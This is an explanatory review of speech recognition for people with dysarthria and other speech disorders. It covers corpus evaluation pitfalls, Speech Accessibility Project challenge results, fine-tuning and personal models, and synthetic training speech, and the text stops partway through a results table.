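Speech collections measure intelligibility in different ways, so their scores are not interchangeable. In UA-Speech, the score is the percentage of words that five untrained listeners wrote down correctly, according to *Cross-lingual Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Improved Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2022). *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) describes a Tamil corpus in which two speech pathologists rated each speaker on a seven-point scale.

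Researchers also classify the same speaker's severity differently. Alsayegh and Masood count TORGO's speaker F03 as moderate, while *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* counts her as mild. Her word error rate in that study was 20.2%, and including her raises the mild group's average from 2.7% to 8.6%.

The same study groups SAP speakers by how many errors an earlier recogniser made on their speech. This helps identify speakers who are hard to recognise, but it can't provide independent evidence that recognisers do worse on severe dysarthria, because the errors define the groups. Labels from models can also be wrong. Muller and colleagues applied an outside severity classifier to two corpora and found it was right only 13.3% of the time on TORGO, worse than guessing.

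Researchers have suggested measuring severity by how far each person's speech departs from that of healthy speakers in the same corpus. This avoids converting between scales, but they have not validated it as a common measure. It could also count noise as severity if the patients' recordings are noisier than the healthy speakers'.

### Which conclusions survive?

Errors still rose with severity when TORGO was tested without shared prompts, and when the recogniser was trained on SAP without any speech from TORGO's speakers. In the second test, WERs ranged from 2.1% for a mildly affected man to 76.4% for the most severely affected one.

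Models trained on TORGO lose their very low error rates when the training and test recordings share no prompts. Hui and colleagues tested Whisper large-v2, without fine-tuning, on such recordings. Its word error rate on sentences from mildly affected speakers was 5.2%, compared with 35.6% for their own fine-tuned model. On sentences from severely affected speakers, the rates were 56.3% and 83.8%. Their model did better only on single words from people with severe dysarthria, where both systems got nearly everything wrong. A low error rate on TORGO therefore does not prove that fine-tuning worked, though the two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that fine-tuning is useless.

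Without shared prompts, sentences remain easier to recognize than single words for some systems but not others. In Yue and colleagues' test on severely impaired speech, the WER was 48.3% for sentences and 82.0% for words when the language model was trained on TORGO's prompts. With the audiobook language models, it was 86.4% for sentences and 80.2% for words. Whisper still did far better on sentences in the test without shared prompts, presumably because it has learned much more about ordinary English.

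Systems can keep the same ranking even when their error rates change from one corpus to another. Aboeitta and colleagues tested four of their systems on a corpus not used in training. The systems did far worse, but their order stayed the same whichever corpus they were trained on.

Near-perfect detection of dysarthria on UA-Speech or TORGO remains unproven. The classifiers may have learned something about speech as well as noise. Jouaiti and Ma caution that their experiments do not show how much each contributed to the classifiers' accuracy.

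### A better test, and a use for older corpora

A test that avoids these faults would follow six rules:

1. Put each person in only one of the training, development and test sets, and check for duplicate recordings under different names.
2. Keep the test sentences out of all training material, including the text used to train a language model or error corrector.
3. Record patients and healthy speakers with the same equipment in the same room, then check whether a classifier can tell the groups apart from the silences.
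4. Use one severity scale, and say which it is.
5. Report results for each speaker, with an interval based on the number of speakers rather than utterances, and test competing systems on the same people.
6. Repeat the test on a corpus that another team recorded.

The 2025 SAP challenge kept its speakers separate and removed repeated sentences from the final scoring. A small corpus may not have enough data for this. Hui and colleagues had to discard about 36% of their training recordings and 45% of their test recordings. For Hungarian, Italian and Dutch, Muller and colleagues had so little dysarthric speech that they used all of it for training, so they cannot say how well those recognisers work for new speakers.

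Older corpora are still useful for testing recognisers trained on other speech, such as the SAP-trained version of Whisper, but only if the training data did not include the old recordings. UA-Speech also suits tests of devices that respond to a fixed list of commands, because these systems are supposed to know the words in advance. TORGO's repeated prompts let researchers compare how different people pronounce the same sentence, and its measurements of mouth movements can help explain why the pronunciations differ.

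## How far does training on more disordered speech close the gap?

Training on other people's disordered speech removes about a third of a recogniser's errors when both the speaker and the sentence are new to it. Headline results often show a reduction closer to half, because some tests repeat sentences from the training data or compare the trained system with a different recogniser. People with very severe disorders gain most in absolute terms, but a fine-tuned recogniser still gets about 31% of the characters wrong when they say sentences that weren't in its training data. Nearly all the evidence is for English, and most of it comes from the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP).

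### The first SAP study

In 2024, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues published the first study of SAP recordings. It used the project's first release, which covered only Parkinson's disease. They compared three versions of wav2vec 2.0. Two had been trained to transcribe using audiobooks, one with 100 hours and the other with 960. The third was trained on 151 hours of speech from 190 people with Parkinson's disease. They tested all three on speech from 42 other people with the disease.

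The kind of speech used for training mattered more than the amount. On sentences outside the Parkinson's training set, increasing the training audio from 100 to 960 hours of audiobooks cut the word error rate (WER) from 42.5% to 36.3%. The version trained on Parkinson's speech had a WER of 23.7%, with less than a sixth as much transcribed audio as the 960-hour version.

The Speech Accessibility Project reported that error rates fell for almost everyone in the test, though only modestly for people who stuttered or spoke unusually fast. Even after the recognizer was trained on disordered speech, two of the 42 speakers had word error rates of 67% and 93%.

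General recognisers soon overtook this model. A year later, Whisper large-v2, without any fine-tuning, had a WER of 17.8% on a SAP test that covered a wider range of conditions. Many later results combine a better starting model with more disordered speech, which makes it harder to tell how much the added speech contributed.

### The 2025 challenge

The 2025 challenge used a larger release, with 415 hours of speech from 524 people, though people with Parkinson's disease still supplied about three quarters of it. Zheng and colleagues tried eight openly available recognisers without fine-tuning and chose the most accurate, Whisper large-v2, as the baseline. Its WER was 17.82% on Test2, the hidden recordings that decided the ranking, compared with 22.81% for the newer Whisper large-v3.

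Of the 22 teams, 12 beat the baseline. A team from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan won with a WER of 8.11%, and the next four had WERs between 10.03% and 11.62%. These scores are for new speakers saying new sentences.

The leading teams all fine-tuned either Whisper or NVIDIA's Parakeet. *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system. The Toyohashi team chose Parakeet because it was already an accurate recogniser, whereas researchers often start from models first trained on untranscribed audio.

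The team also cut long recordings into sentences, because SAP participants answer some questions at length and recognisers usually train on short clips. Forced alignment software uses the transcript to find when each word occurs in the recording, so it can cut the audio between sentences. The second-placed team divided recordings into 15-second pieces instead, and also used a recogniser's output as extra training text.

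The winners then averaged several saved copies of their model. The numbers that training adjusts are called weights, and developers usually save copies of them, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. If w₁ … wₖ are the weights in k checkpoints, the merged model has the weights

w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) / k

Each checkpoint fits some accidental details of the training recordings, and averaging tends to cancel these out. The result is a single model, so it needs no more computing power to run than one checkpoint.

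Other leading teams wrote rules to delete invented text, corrected transcripts with a language model, or gave the recogniser information about the speaker's voice. Most teams changed several things at once, so the ranking doesn't show how much each technique helped.

The top five systems averaged a WER of 10.1% on people with Parkinson's disease, compared with 17.1% for the baseline. For people with ALS, the average was 7.4%, compared with 16.9%. The ALS group gained more even though most of the training speech came from people with Parkinson's disease. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have differed less from one another. There were too few speakers with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke to report separate results.

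Scores also depended on which speakers were in the test. The organisers divided 100 test speakers into two sets of 50. The Speech Accessibility Project gives the winning team's WER as about 6% on one set and 8% on the other. In *Towards Inclusive and Fair ASR*, Gohider and Basir (2025) report 10.06% and 11.8% for their own entry. When two systems are tested on different speakers, a lead of one or two percentage points is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

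### A broader second challenge

The second challenge has a better balance of conditions. Its training set has 875 speakers, according to the documentation for dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, a recogniser published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of these, 311 have Parkinson's disease, 167 have ALS, 167 have cerebral palsy, 145 have Down syndrome and 85 have had a stroke. In the hidden tests, only 13 of the 193 speakers have Parkinson's disease. Scores from the two challenges are therefore not comparable.

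The organisers also changed the main measure from WER to character error rate (CER), which they consider closer to human judgments. They added a track for streaming recognisers, which transcribe speech while the person is still speaking. The Speech Accessibility Project announced that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, had chosen the challenge as one of 16 competitions for 2026.

Under the Speech Accessibility Project's contest rules, the team with the most accurate non-streaming system wins a share of $10,000. Teams split the rest equally if no other system beats their streaming system on both speed and accuracy. The organisers release scores on one hidden test set, Test1, during the contest but withhold Test2 scores until the end. They had not released those when Nguyen and colleagues described their entry in November 2026, so only Test1 results are available for comparison.

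On Test1, the official baseline had a character error rate (CER) of 15.26% and a word error rate (WER) of 21.53%. Nguyen and colleagues' best entry had a CER of 7.81% and a WER of 11.69%. Muller and colleagues' entry had a CER of 9.91% and a WER of 14.03%.

Not all of that improvement came from training on disordered speech. Before any fine-tuning, the version of Parakeet that dys-asr started from already had a WER of 17.45% on Test1, well below the official baseline.

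Fine-tuning on incorrect transcripts can also make a recogniser worse. The challenge transcripts include, in square brackets, questions that participants saw on screen but did not read aloud. The first release of dys-asr's model was fine-tuned with these questions still in the transcripts for 31% of the training audio. Its WER on Test1 was 32.08%, almost twice that of the model before fine-tuning. The developers had missed the problem because their own test transcripts had the same fault, and the model's WER on that test was 13.46%.

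The developers removed the bracketed text from the transcripts and retrained the model. On 124 new speakers, the new release had a WER of 11.51%, compared with 24.62% for the original Parakeet. They also dropped recordings longer than 30 seconds, so they can't attribute the whole recovery to better transcripts, though they think that was the main cause.

### Results by condition

For the second challenge, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a larger version of Parakeet on about 950 hours of SAP recordings from more than 1,100 people, then averaged the weights of several fine-tuned models. They used no synthetic speech. The table gives CERs for 41 speakers whose recordings were not used to train the model shown.

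| Condition | Speakers | Whisper large-v3 | Parakeet before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and averaging | 95% interval for the final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 8.00% | 7.51% | 4.76% | 2.37–7.47% |
| ALS | 10 | 11.60% | 8.60% | 4.95% | 2.02–11.67% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 19.59% | 20.37% | 8.49% | 5.01–14.34% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 15.12% | 14.73% | 7.00% | 5.01–9.72% |
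| Stroke | 4 | 20.76% | 20.59% | 8.56% | 3.00–17.21% |
| All | 41 | 12.73% | 12.16% | 6.09% | 4.52–8.00% |

Fine-tuning narrowed the differences between conditions. The character error rate for cerebral palsy was 2.7 times that for Parkinson's disease before fine-tuning and 1.8 times after. But the groups are small, and the intervals before and after fine-tuning overlap for Parkinson's disease, ALS and stroke.

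Nguyen and colleagues also used these 41 people's recordings to choose between versions of their system, which makes the results optimistic. The same model's CER was 6.09% on this group and 7.87% on Test1. When the researchers reweighted the group's results to match the conditions in the hidden tests, the CER rose to 6.79%, so the mix of conditions may explain part of the difference.

After fine-tuning, WER ranged from 1.2% to 71.5% among the 124 people in Dys-asr's results, so an average can hide large differences between speakers. WER was below 10% for 65 of them but above 30% for 12. The average per speaker was 7.5% for Parkinson's disease, 9.4% for ALS, 14.8% for stroke, 20.4% for cerebral palsy and 21.6% for Down syndrome.

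### New speakers and familiar sentences

SAP participants read many of the same prompts, so a recogniser can learn the wording of the prompts as well as ways of speaking. To compare the two effects, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned one model, holding back some recordings from 300 of its training speakers. They then tested it on those recordings and on recordings from 124 new speakers. The figures are character error rates (CERs).

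| Speaker | Sentence | Parakeet before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | In the training data | 13.87% | 1.45% |
| In the training data | New | 9.32% | 5.02% |
| New | In the training data | 16.18% | 2.58% |
| New | New | 9.89% | 6.42% |

After fine-tuning, Parakeet's CER for new speakers was 2.58% on familiar sentences and 6.42% on new ones. The original Parakeet did worse on the familiar sentences, so they were not inherently easier. Fine-tuning removed 84% of Parakeet's errors on familiar sentences and 35% on new ones.

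Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues had seen the same effect in their 2024 study. Training on Parkinson's speech lowered the WER from 45.4% to 5.2% on sentences that the training speakers had also read, but the researchers considered this result too optimistic as a guide to performance on other text.

The familiar and new sentences in Nguyen and colleagues' test also differed in length, since many familiar prompts were short commands. When the researchers compared recordings of similar length, the CER was 4.89% for familiar sentences and 8.32% for new ones. The groups still differed in speakers and types of prompt, so familiarity may not explain all the remaining difference. The held-back recordings also came from the same sessions as the training recordings, which may exaggerate the benefit of training on a speaker's voice.

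### A third of errors, or half?

In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Google researchers Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) added 1,158 hours of disordered speech from 1,246 people in Project Euphonia to about 100,000 hours of other transcribed speech, and trained a large multilingual recogniser on the mixture. They tested it on 199 other people, who said phrases that were not in the Euphonia training set. Adding the disordered speech reduced the WER by 33%.

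The table separates tests that changed only the training data from those in which something else could have helped.

| Test on new speakers | Same underlying model in both systems? | Only new sentences? | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 35% of word errors |
| Tobin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 33% of word errors |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 35% of character errors |
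| Takahashi and colleagues | No | Yes | 54% of word errors |
| dys-asr | Yes | No | 53% of word errors |

The three tests that kept the model the same and used only new sentences gave very similar results, although they used different recognisers and amounts of data. The winning 2025 entry started from Parakeet, but its 54% is relative to Whisper. Dys-asr's test set had the same number of speakers and recordings as Nguyen and colleagues' set of new speakers, in which 78% of recordings repeated sentences from their training data.

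Moure and colleagues halved Voxtral-Small's WER by fine-tuning it on SAP recordings. They split the recordings by speaker, but participants share prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from sentences that appeared in both the training and test data.

A third may not be the most that training can achieve, because Dys-asr's model was still improving when training stopped. But the comparisons can't show how much another thousand hours would help, because they used different models and test speakers. Measuring that would require training the same model on progressively larger parts of SAP and testing each version on the same people.

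### Who gains most?

Nguyen and colleagues divided their 124 new speakers into four groups by Whisper's CER on their speech. Because Whisper's errors defined the groups, they measured how fine-tuning affected Parakeet rather than Whisper. The results below are for new sentences only.

| Whisper's CER on the group | Speakers | Parakeet before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
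| Mild: below 5% | 37 | 2.38% | 1.91% | 20% |
| Moderate: 5–15% | 38 | 5.57% | 4.04% | 27% |
| Severe: 15–30% | 23 | 17.00% | 10.89% | 36% |
| Very severe: 30% or more | 26 | 51.88% | 30.62% | 41% |

The very severe group's character error rate (CER) fell by 21 percentage points, while the mild group's fell by less than half a point. The very severe group's CER was still 16 times the mild group's, down from 22 times. On all recordings, most of which repeated training sentences, the very severe group's CER fell much further, from 56.4% to 16.4%.

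The pattern may depend on how researchers define severity. In the Google study, where speech therapists rated the speakers, the WER fell from 10.7% to 7.3% for mild disorders, from 29.5% to 19.6% for moderate ones, and from 48.1% to 31.3% for severe ones. Those are reductions of 32%, 34% and 35%, so training lowered each group's errors by nearly the same proportion and left the relative gap almost unchanged.

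Accuracy can also improve on average while getting worse for the people with the highest error rates. Nguyen and colleagues found that several other changes to their system made no difference overall but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers. They did not test whether the remaining error rates are low enough for everyday use.

### Does it harm recognition of typical speech?

Fine-tuning on disordered speech can make a recogniser less accurate on typical speech, because it changes weights that the model also uses for typical speakers. A company that offers one recogniser to everyone can't accept a large loss of accuracy on typical speech. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) describes a version of Whisper fine-tuned on both typical and dysarthric speech. Its recognition of typical speech got much worse on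 UA-Speech but stayed about the same on TORGO.

The balance between disordered and typical speech in the training data appears to matter. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a language model to transcribe speech using a mixture of 30% Euphonia recordings and 70% audiobooks. This improved recognition of disordered speech with little loss on audiobooks. Training on either source alone generalised very poorly.

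Tobin and colleagues tested several mixtures of training data. The weight in the table controls how often training draws on disordered speech relative to the other sources. All results are word error rates (WERs).

| Weight of disordered speech | Mild disorder | Moderate disorder | Severe disorder | Typical speech, audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 8.2% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 2.4% |
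| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 2.6% |

At the best weight, 0.1, accuracy on typical speech did not change on audiobooks or on a separate test of American English. Raising the weight on disordered speech to 10 slightly reduced accuracy on typical speech and on mildly and moderately disordered speech, possibly because the model fitted the limited set of Euphonia phrases too closely.

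This also limits what we can conclude from the SAP challenges about general products. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on SAP recordings alone and did not report results on typical speech. The model could suit an app for people with speech disorders, but developers would need to test it further before using it in a product for everyone.

### Spontaneous speech

Prompts read aloud are easier to transcribe than ordinary talk, which has pauses, restarts and unexpected names. In the 2024 SAP study, training on Parkinson's speech still reduced the WER on answers to open questions from 37.0% to 23.1%. The model was trained on similar answers from other people, so this result covers new speakers and new wording, but not a new kind of task.

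The disordered speech used to train Google's recogniser contained only prompted phrases, so conversation was a harder test. Tobin and colleagues tried it on more than 1,500 conversational recordings from 29 people. Errors fell by 26%, compared with 33% on prompted speech. Most of the benefit carried over, but the two groups had different speakers. The conversational group had no one whose speech was rated typical and a higher proportion of people with severe disorders.

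SAP is less informative about conversation. Its participants answer questions alone, in about four sentences, without anyone interrupting or asking them to repeat a word. People whose severe disorder makes spontaneous speech uncomfortable can record single words instead of answering the open questions. This lets them take part but leaves fewer examples of how they talk in daily life.

In the streaming track, Nguyen and colleagues' fastest entry ran on ordinary processors without a graphics chip. It typically displayed its first lasting word after 0.42 seconds and its final text 0.44 seconds after the speech ended. Its CER was 8.07%, close to the 7.81% of their best non-streaming entry. However, the test recordings have fixed endings, so the system doesn't have to decide whether a silent person has finished speaking. A fast recogniser could still cut off someone who blocks in the middle of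 a command.

### Other languages

Little is known about whether English recordings help speakers of other languages. Rachid Riad, a founder of the French company Callyope, told the Speech Accessibility Project that the 2025 challenge data had improved recognition on the company's own recordings in several languages. The project's article gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

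Training on disordered speech in one language could plausibly help with others, since slow speech and weak voices occur in every language. But a model also has to recognise the words and sounds of each language. Qwen3-ASR, the multilingual recogniser that Muller and colleagues used for their non-English tests, does not support Akan, Ga, Luganda, Swahili, Tamil or Slovak. Their inventory has 194 dysarthric speakers of these languages. Muller and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about other languages from SAP, and their result for Mandarin came from only seven speakers.

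In the Google study, adding disordered English to the training data did not change the recogniser's WER of 19.4% on typical speech in 18 other languages. The researchers did not test disordered speech in those languages, so the study does not show whether the extra training helps with it. They recommend collecting such speech.

### Have commercial products improved?

According to the Speech Accessibility Project, Microsoft used the project's recordings to improve the accuracy of its Azure speech service by 18–60%, depending on the speaker's disability. Microsoft was making the improvement available to outside customers, so it could also help people who use other companies' apps. Aadhrik Kuila, a Microsoft product manager, said the company also ran its usual tests on typical speech to check that accuracy didn't fall.

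The announcement omits the error rates before and after the change, the number of people tested, and which group gained 18% and which gained 60%. If the percentages refer to errors removed, a WER of 30% would drop to 24.6% with the 18% gain and to 12% with the 60% gain. The claim is consistent with the published research, but a customer with cerebral palsy can't tell from it how well Azure will work for them.

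SAP's other funders do not appear to have published comparable figures for their products. In its study, Google showed that one large recogniser could serve both groups but did not say whether it had put that version into a product. Apple describes research on 11,184 SAP recordings from 434 speakers, but its models rate qualities such as breathiness and imprecise consonants instead of transcribing speech. Amazon and Meta also receive SAP recordings, and either could have improved its products without publishing the results.

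## Can personal models and synthetic speech make up for missing data?

A personal model can make up for much of the missing data, but only for the person whose speech was recorded to train it. After one German speaker recorded 1.4 hours of speech, the word error rate (WER) on read sentences fell from 128% to 16%. Synthetic speech brings smaller and less reliable gains, mostly for people whose recordings developers already have.

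### How to build a personal model

Personalisation starts with the speaker reading a list of sentences aloud. The text on the screen also serves as the transcript, so nobody has to type out what a hard-to-understand speaker said. Google's Project Euphonia gave most of its participants 1,500 prompts, such as "Turn on the TV", according to *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset* (Tomanek and MacDonald, 2021). Participants said 100 of the phrases five times each. Developers keep some recordings for testing and fine-tune a recogniser on the rest.

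Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted grid is, apart from a fixed scaling factor,

W′ = W + B × A

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training sets only 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This takes less memory, and each user's additions fit in a small file.

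*Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (Muller, Tóth and Roberts, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using about 33 minutes of training recordings from a Hungarian man with severe dysarthria after a stroke. Whisper's character error rate (CER) on new sentences fell from 29.5% to 13.9% with LoRA and 11.4% with full fine-tuning. The LoRA file took up 63 megabytes and the fully fine-tuned model 3.1 gigabytes, so a service with 10,000 users would need about 0.6 terabytes of storage for LoRA files or 31 terabytes for full models. A larger LoRA file, of 115 megabytes, lowered the CER to 12.1%.

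Most of the improvement came from adapting the encoder. When the researchers applied LoRA only to the decoder, the CER was 24.2%, so the model mainly needed to learn how the man's speech sounded. Training on a small set of recordings can also make a recogniser less accurate. The same approach raised the CER of NVIDIA's Parakeet from 50.6% to 69.1%, and the model's output included fragments of English and Russian.

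Once a personal model works well enough to use, the user's corrections can supply more training data. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* describes an app in which the user presses a large button, speaks, and can edit the resulting text. A server then stores the corrected text with the recording. The German speaker who used the app added 8.8 hours of speech this way.

### Google's early results

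By 2021, Google had trained personal models for about 430 people who had each recorded at least 300 phrases. For people with severe disorders, the median word error rate (WER) on home-automation phrases fell from about 89% to 13%. None of the test phrases appeared in the training recordings, but they were short and covered a narrow range of subjects, so the result is weak evidence of how well personal models would handle dictation.

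Tomanek and MacDonald also looked at the people for whom personalisation worked badly. Dysarthria from cerebral palsy was particularly difficult. Some people with mild or no impairment also had surprisingly high error rates, and they tended to have fewer recordings and more background noise. Better recording conditions might have helped these people more than a better model.

Google's follow-up, by Tobin and Tomanek, suggested that a few minutes of recordings are often enough for home control.

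### How much recording is enough?

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on 92 hours of fairy tales read aloud by the German speaker, who has dysarthria from a viral brain disease. They tested it on other fairy-tale recordings and on speech that the speaker had corrected in the app. The table gives the WERs.

| Training recordings | Fairy tales | Everyday use |
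|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| 89.8 hours, all the read training speech | – | 7.8% |
| 98.6 hours, including corrections | 9.7% | – |

Extra recordings improved recognition of fairy tales much less after the first 22.5 hours. Between 1.4 and 22.5 hours, each extra hour cut the WER by about 0.24 percentage points. Over the next 76 hours, each one cut it by about 0.013 points.

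Everyday speech required far more training recordings. With 1.4 hours, the model still got more than a third of the words wrong, and going from 22.5 to 89.8 hours more than halved the errors. This is probably because the everyday speech differed more from the training material in wording and manner. A test that resembles the training prompts can therefore make a personal model seem fully trained when more recordings would still improve it.

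The everyday figures rely on reference transcripts that the user made by correcting the app's output, so any mistake the user overlooked would count as correct if a later model repeated it. The researchers also couldn't measure how much training on the corrections improved everyday recognition, because the corrected recordings were the everyday test.

In the Hungarian study, five minutes of recordings cut the character error rate from 29.5% to 22.5%. Ten minutes cut it to 18.9%, and 30 minutes to 14.2%. Five minutes therefore brought 46% of the improvement that 30 minutes did.

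Results for other speakers vary widely, even with similar methods. The researcher with cerebral palsy who trained a model on his own European Portuguese speech recorded 765 sentences, or 3 hours and 22 minutes. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* reports that the training cut Whisper large-v3's WER from 30.4% to 12.4%. His co-author wrote the test sentences without seeing the training set, and the researcher recorded them on a different day, which makes the result more convincing than a random split of his recordings would.

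The Czech speaker with a tracheostomy supplied about 27 hours of training speech, but the character error rate was still 43% on scripted conversation and 64% on spontaneous conversation. The developers used a much smaller version of Whisper to keep the system fast, so some of the remaining errors may come from the smaller model rather than the severity of the disorder.

Full fine-tuning also beat LoRA for the German speaker, with LoRA models making 15–39% more errors with the same recordings. The best method may depend on how much data there is. Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts where the added weights go during training, in *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts*. It beat full fine-tuning by about 23% on the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) recordings. On the Hungarian man's half-hour of speech,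 AdaLoRA hardly improved on the original model, perhaps because training was too short to settle where the weights should go.

### The effort of recording

These hours are hard to record for someone who tires easily. At half an hour of usable speech a day, 1.4 hours would take three days, 22.5 hours 45 days, and 92 hours about six months. The German speaker needed long breaks and told the researchers that recording would have been impossible without a tool that worked at home and needed no supervision.

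The Delta article *Computer outperforms humans in speech recognition*, from Delft University of Technology, describes a teaching assistant with dysarthria who travelled by train from Amsterdam to record in a soundproof studio. He called talking "very tiring" and had to pause to swallow. Days of work produced just over eight hours of speech in Dutch and English.

Boredom is also a problem. The Czech speaker, a teenager, called reading sentences "a drag" and said it brought a sense of futility. The researchers replaced most of the reading with what they call artificial conversations. A language model wrote dialogues about the teenager's interests, and a synthetic voice played one character. The teenager repeated the other character's lines during gaps in the audio. Because the line for each gap was set in advance, the software could label the teenager's recordings automatically.

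*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* reports that these sessions produced an average of 420 words each, compared with 230 for reading. The whole collection still took 137 sessions averaging about 17 minutes, which is most of a year at the usual rate of three a week.

Correcting a personal model's transcripts during daily use spreads the effort out and produces recordings of things the person wants to say. But the model must already be useful, and someone who can't type may need help making the corrections.

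### Can a personal model beat a human listener?

A personal model can transcribe some speakers more accurately than people who have only the audio. In the Euphonia study, three speech professionals each transcribed 30 recordings per speaker. The personal models made fewer errors on average, and their advantage grew with the severity of the disorder.

Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, tested recognition of longer speech, both read and spontaneous, from one person with severe dysarthria. Human listeners had an average word error rate (WER) above 70%. So did three off-the-shelf recognisers: Whisper large-v3, Google's Chirp 3 and the multilingual system Omnilingual. Personalised models did better than the listeners, but their WERs stayed above 23%. Spontaneous speech and longer read sentences remained difficult.

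The Delft group behind that study also worked with the teaching assistant, who may be the same speaker. Visitors to a science festival got an average of 35.5% of his words right, while his personal model got 86.4% right. The model was trained on hours of his speech, an advantage the visitors lacked.

Listeners who know the speaker are harder to outperform, and the best of the Czech speaker's assistants still did better than the personal model. A personal model is therefore most useful when the speaker is talking to strangers or has nobody familiar there to interpret.

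### When a person's speech changes

Recording early takes less effort for someone with ALS, but their speech may sound different by the time they need the personal model. Later recordings match their speech at that point better but are harder to make.

The single-speaker models in this section were made for people with cerebral palsy, a stroke, injuries or a viral brain disease, so they can't show how fast a model becomes outdated as ALS or Parkinson's disease progresses. The Karlsruhe researchers also used the speaker's first recordings for the fairy-tale test and later ones for training. That test therefore measures how well a model recognises speech from before its training recordings, but a person with a progressive disease needs it to recognise their speech afterwards.

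Short, regular updates might keep a model current. Five or ten minutes of speech made a clear difference for the Hungarian man, and an app that saves corrections would collect recent speech without separate recording sessions. Neither study tested whether such updates can keep up with a worsening disorder. Developers would also have to decide when to drop old recordings, because these may teach the model sounds that the person no longer makes.

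Speakers' own speech can also improve. The Dutch teaching assistant says all the talking has made his speech much better, and the Delft researchers plan to test the model on how he speaks now. The German speaker also reported better speech and more confidence, because the app was there as a fallback.

### What can people use now?

Ready-made options are limited, especially outside English. Voiceitt, a company that sells personalised speech recognition, and Google's Euphonia helped establish the approach. The Czech researchers found that such systems focus heavily on English and built their own. Cave's three participants with ALS had limited success with a personalised captioning app from Google.

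Euphonia's free toolkit for building a personal model suits developers better than most users, and by default it sends recordings to Google's cloud services. Some people will not want to send them there, because a voice can reveal a health condition.

The Portuguese researcher avoided the cloud by training and running his model on his own desktop computer, an Apple Mac Studio. His phone app, AVoz, sends his speech to that computer over an encrypted connection and reads the transcript aloud in a synthetic voice, on average 1.85 seconds after he finishes speaking. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to colleagues. Some transcription errors, such as "I scream" for "ice cream", don't matter because the two phrases sound the same when read aloud.

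*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* comes with the code and a step-by-step recording guide so that other people with speech disabilities, or their relatives, can build their own system. The method needs a powerful computer and some technical skill, and its creator has programmed since childhood. He describes the app as a working prototype and plans to test it with other users.

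### How developers make synthetic speech

Typical speech is plentiful, but it is a poor replacement for a person's own recordings. Meszka (2026), in *Exploring Bilingual Phoneme-Level Contrastive Learning for Personalized Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, trained recognisers for one speaker of Dutch and English. Replacing some of the dysarthric speech with typical speech made recognition worse. Adding typical speech to the full set of dysarthric recordings improved it, though this also increased the amount of training data. Developers therefore try to make typical speech sound more like the speech they need.

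The simplest way to add training data is to alter the speed or pitch of existing recordings. This adds variety with almost no effort, but it adds no new words and doesn't reproduce slurred consonants. For the Czech speaker, whose voice often fades to a whisper, the developers slowed the speech, added pauses, and removed pitch altogether by replacing the tone of the voice with noise. Slowing alone worked slightly better than all three changes together on scripted speech, but much worse on spontaneous conversation, with a character error rate of 87% compared with 64%.

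Voice conversion uses a neural network to give one person's recording the qualities of another person's speech. In *Towards Inclusive ASR*, Li, Yeo and colleagues (2025) trained a converter on UA-Speech, which is in English, and applied it to healthy speakers of other languages. This produced imitation dysarthric speech in languages that have few real recordings. However, three standard converters failed to imitate the Czech speaker, whose voice was too unlike their training data.

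Text-to-speech can produce any sentence, so it also adds new wording to the training data. The developer trains or prompts a speech generator with dysarthric recordings and gives it text to turn into speech. In *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed only one sentence, about seven seconds long, from each of TORGO's eight speakers with dysarthria. They then used a generator to produce thousands of audiobook sentences in imitations of those speakers' voices. The generator had been trained mostly on typical speech, so it could smooth out the irregularities that a recogniser needs to learn.

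### Does synthetic speech help with real speech?

The table shows error rates on real recordings before and after developers added synthetic speech to the training data.

| Test speakers | Synthetic speech added | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian man, FastConformer model | Text-to-speech | CER | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| Hungarian man, Whisper | Text-to-speech | CER | 14.7% | 12.2% |
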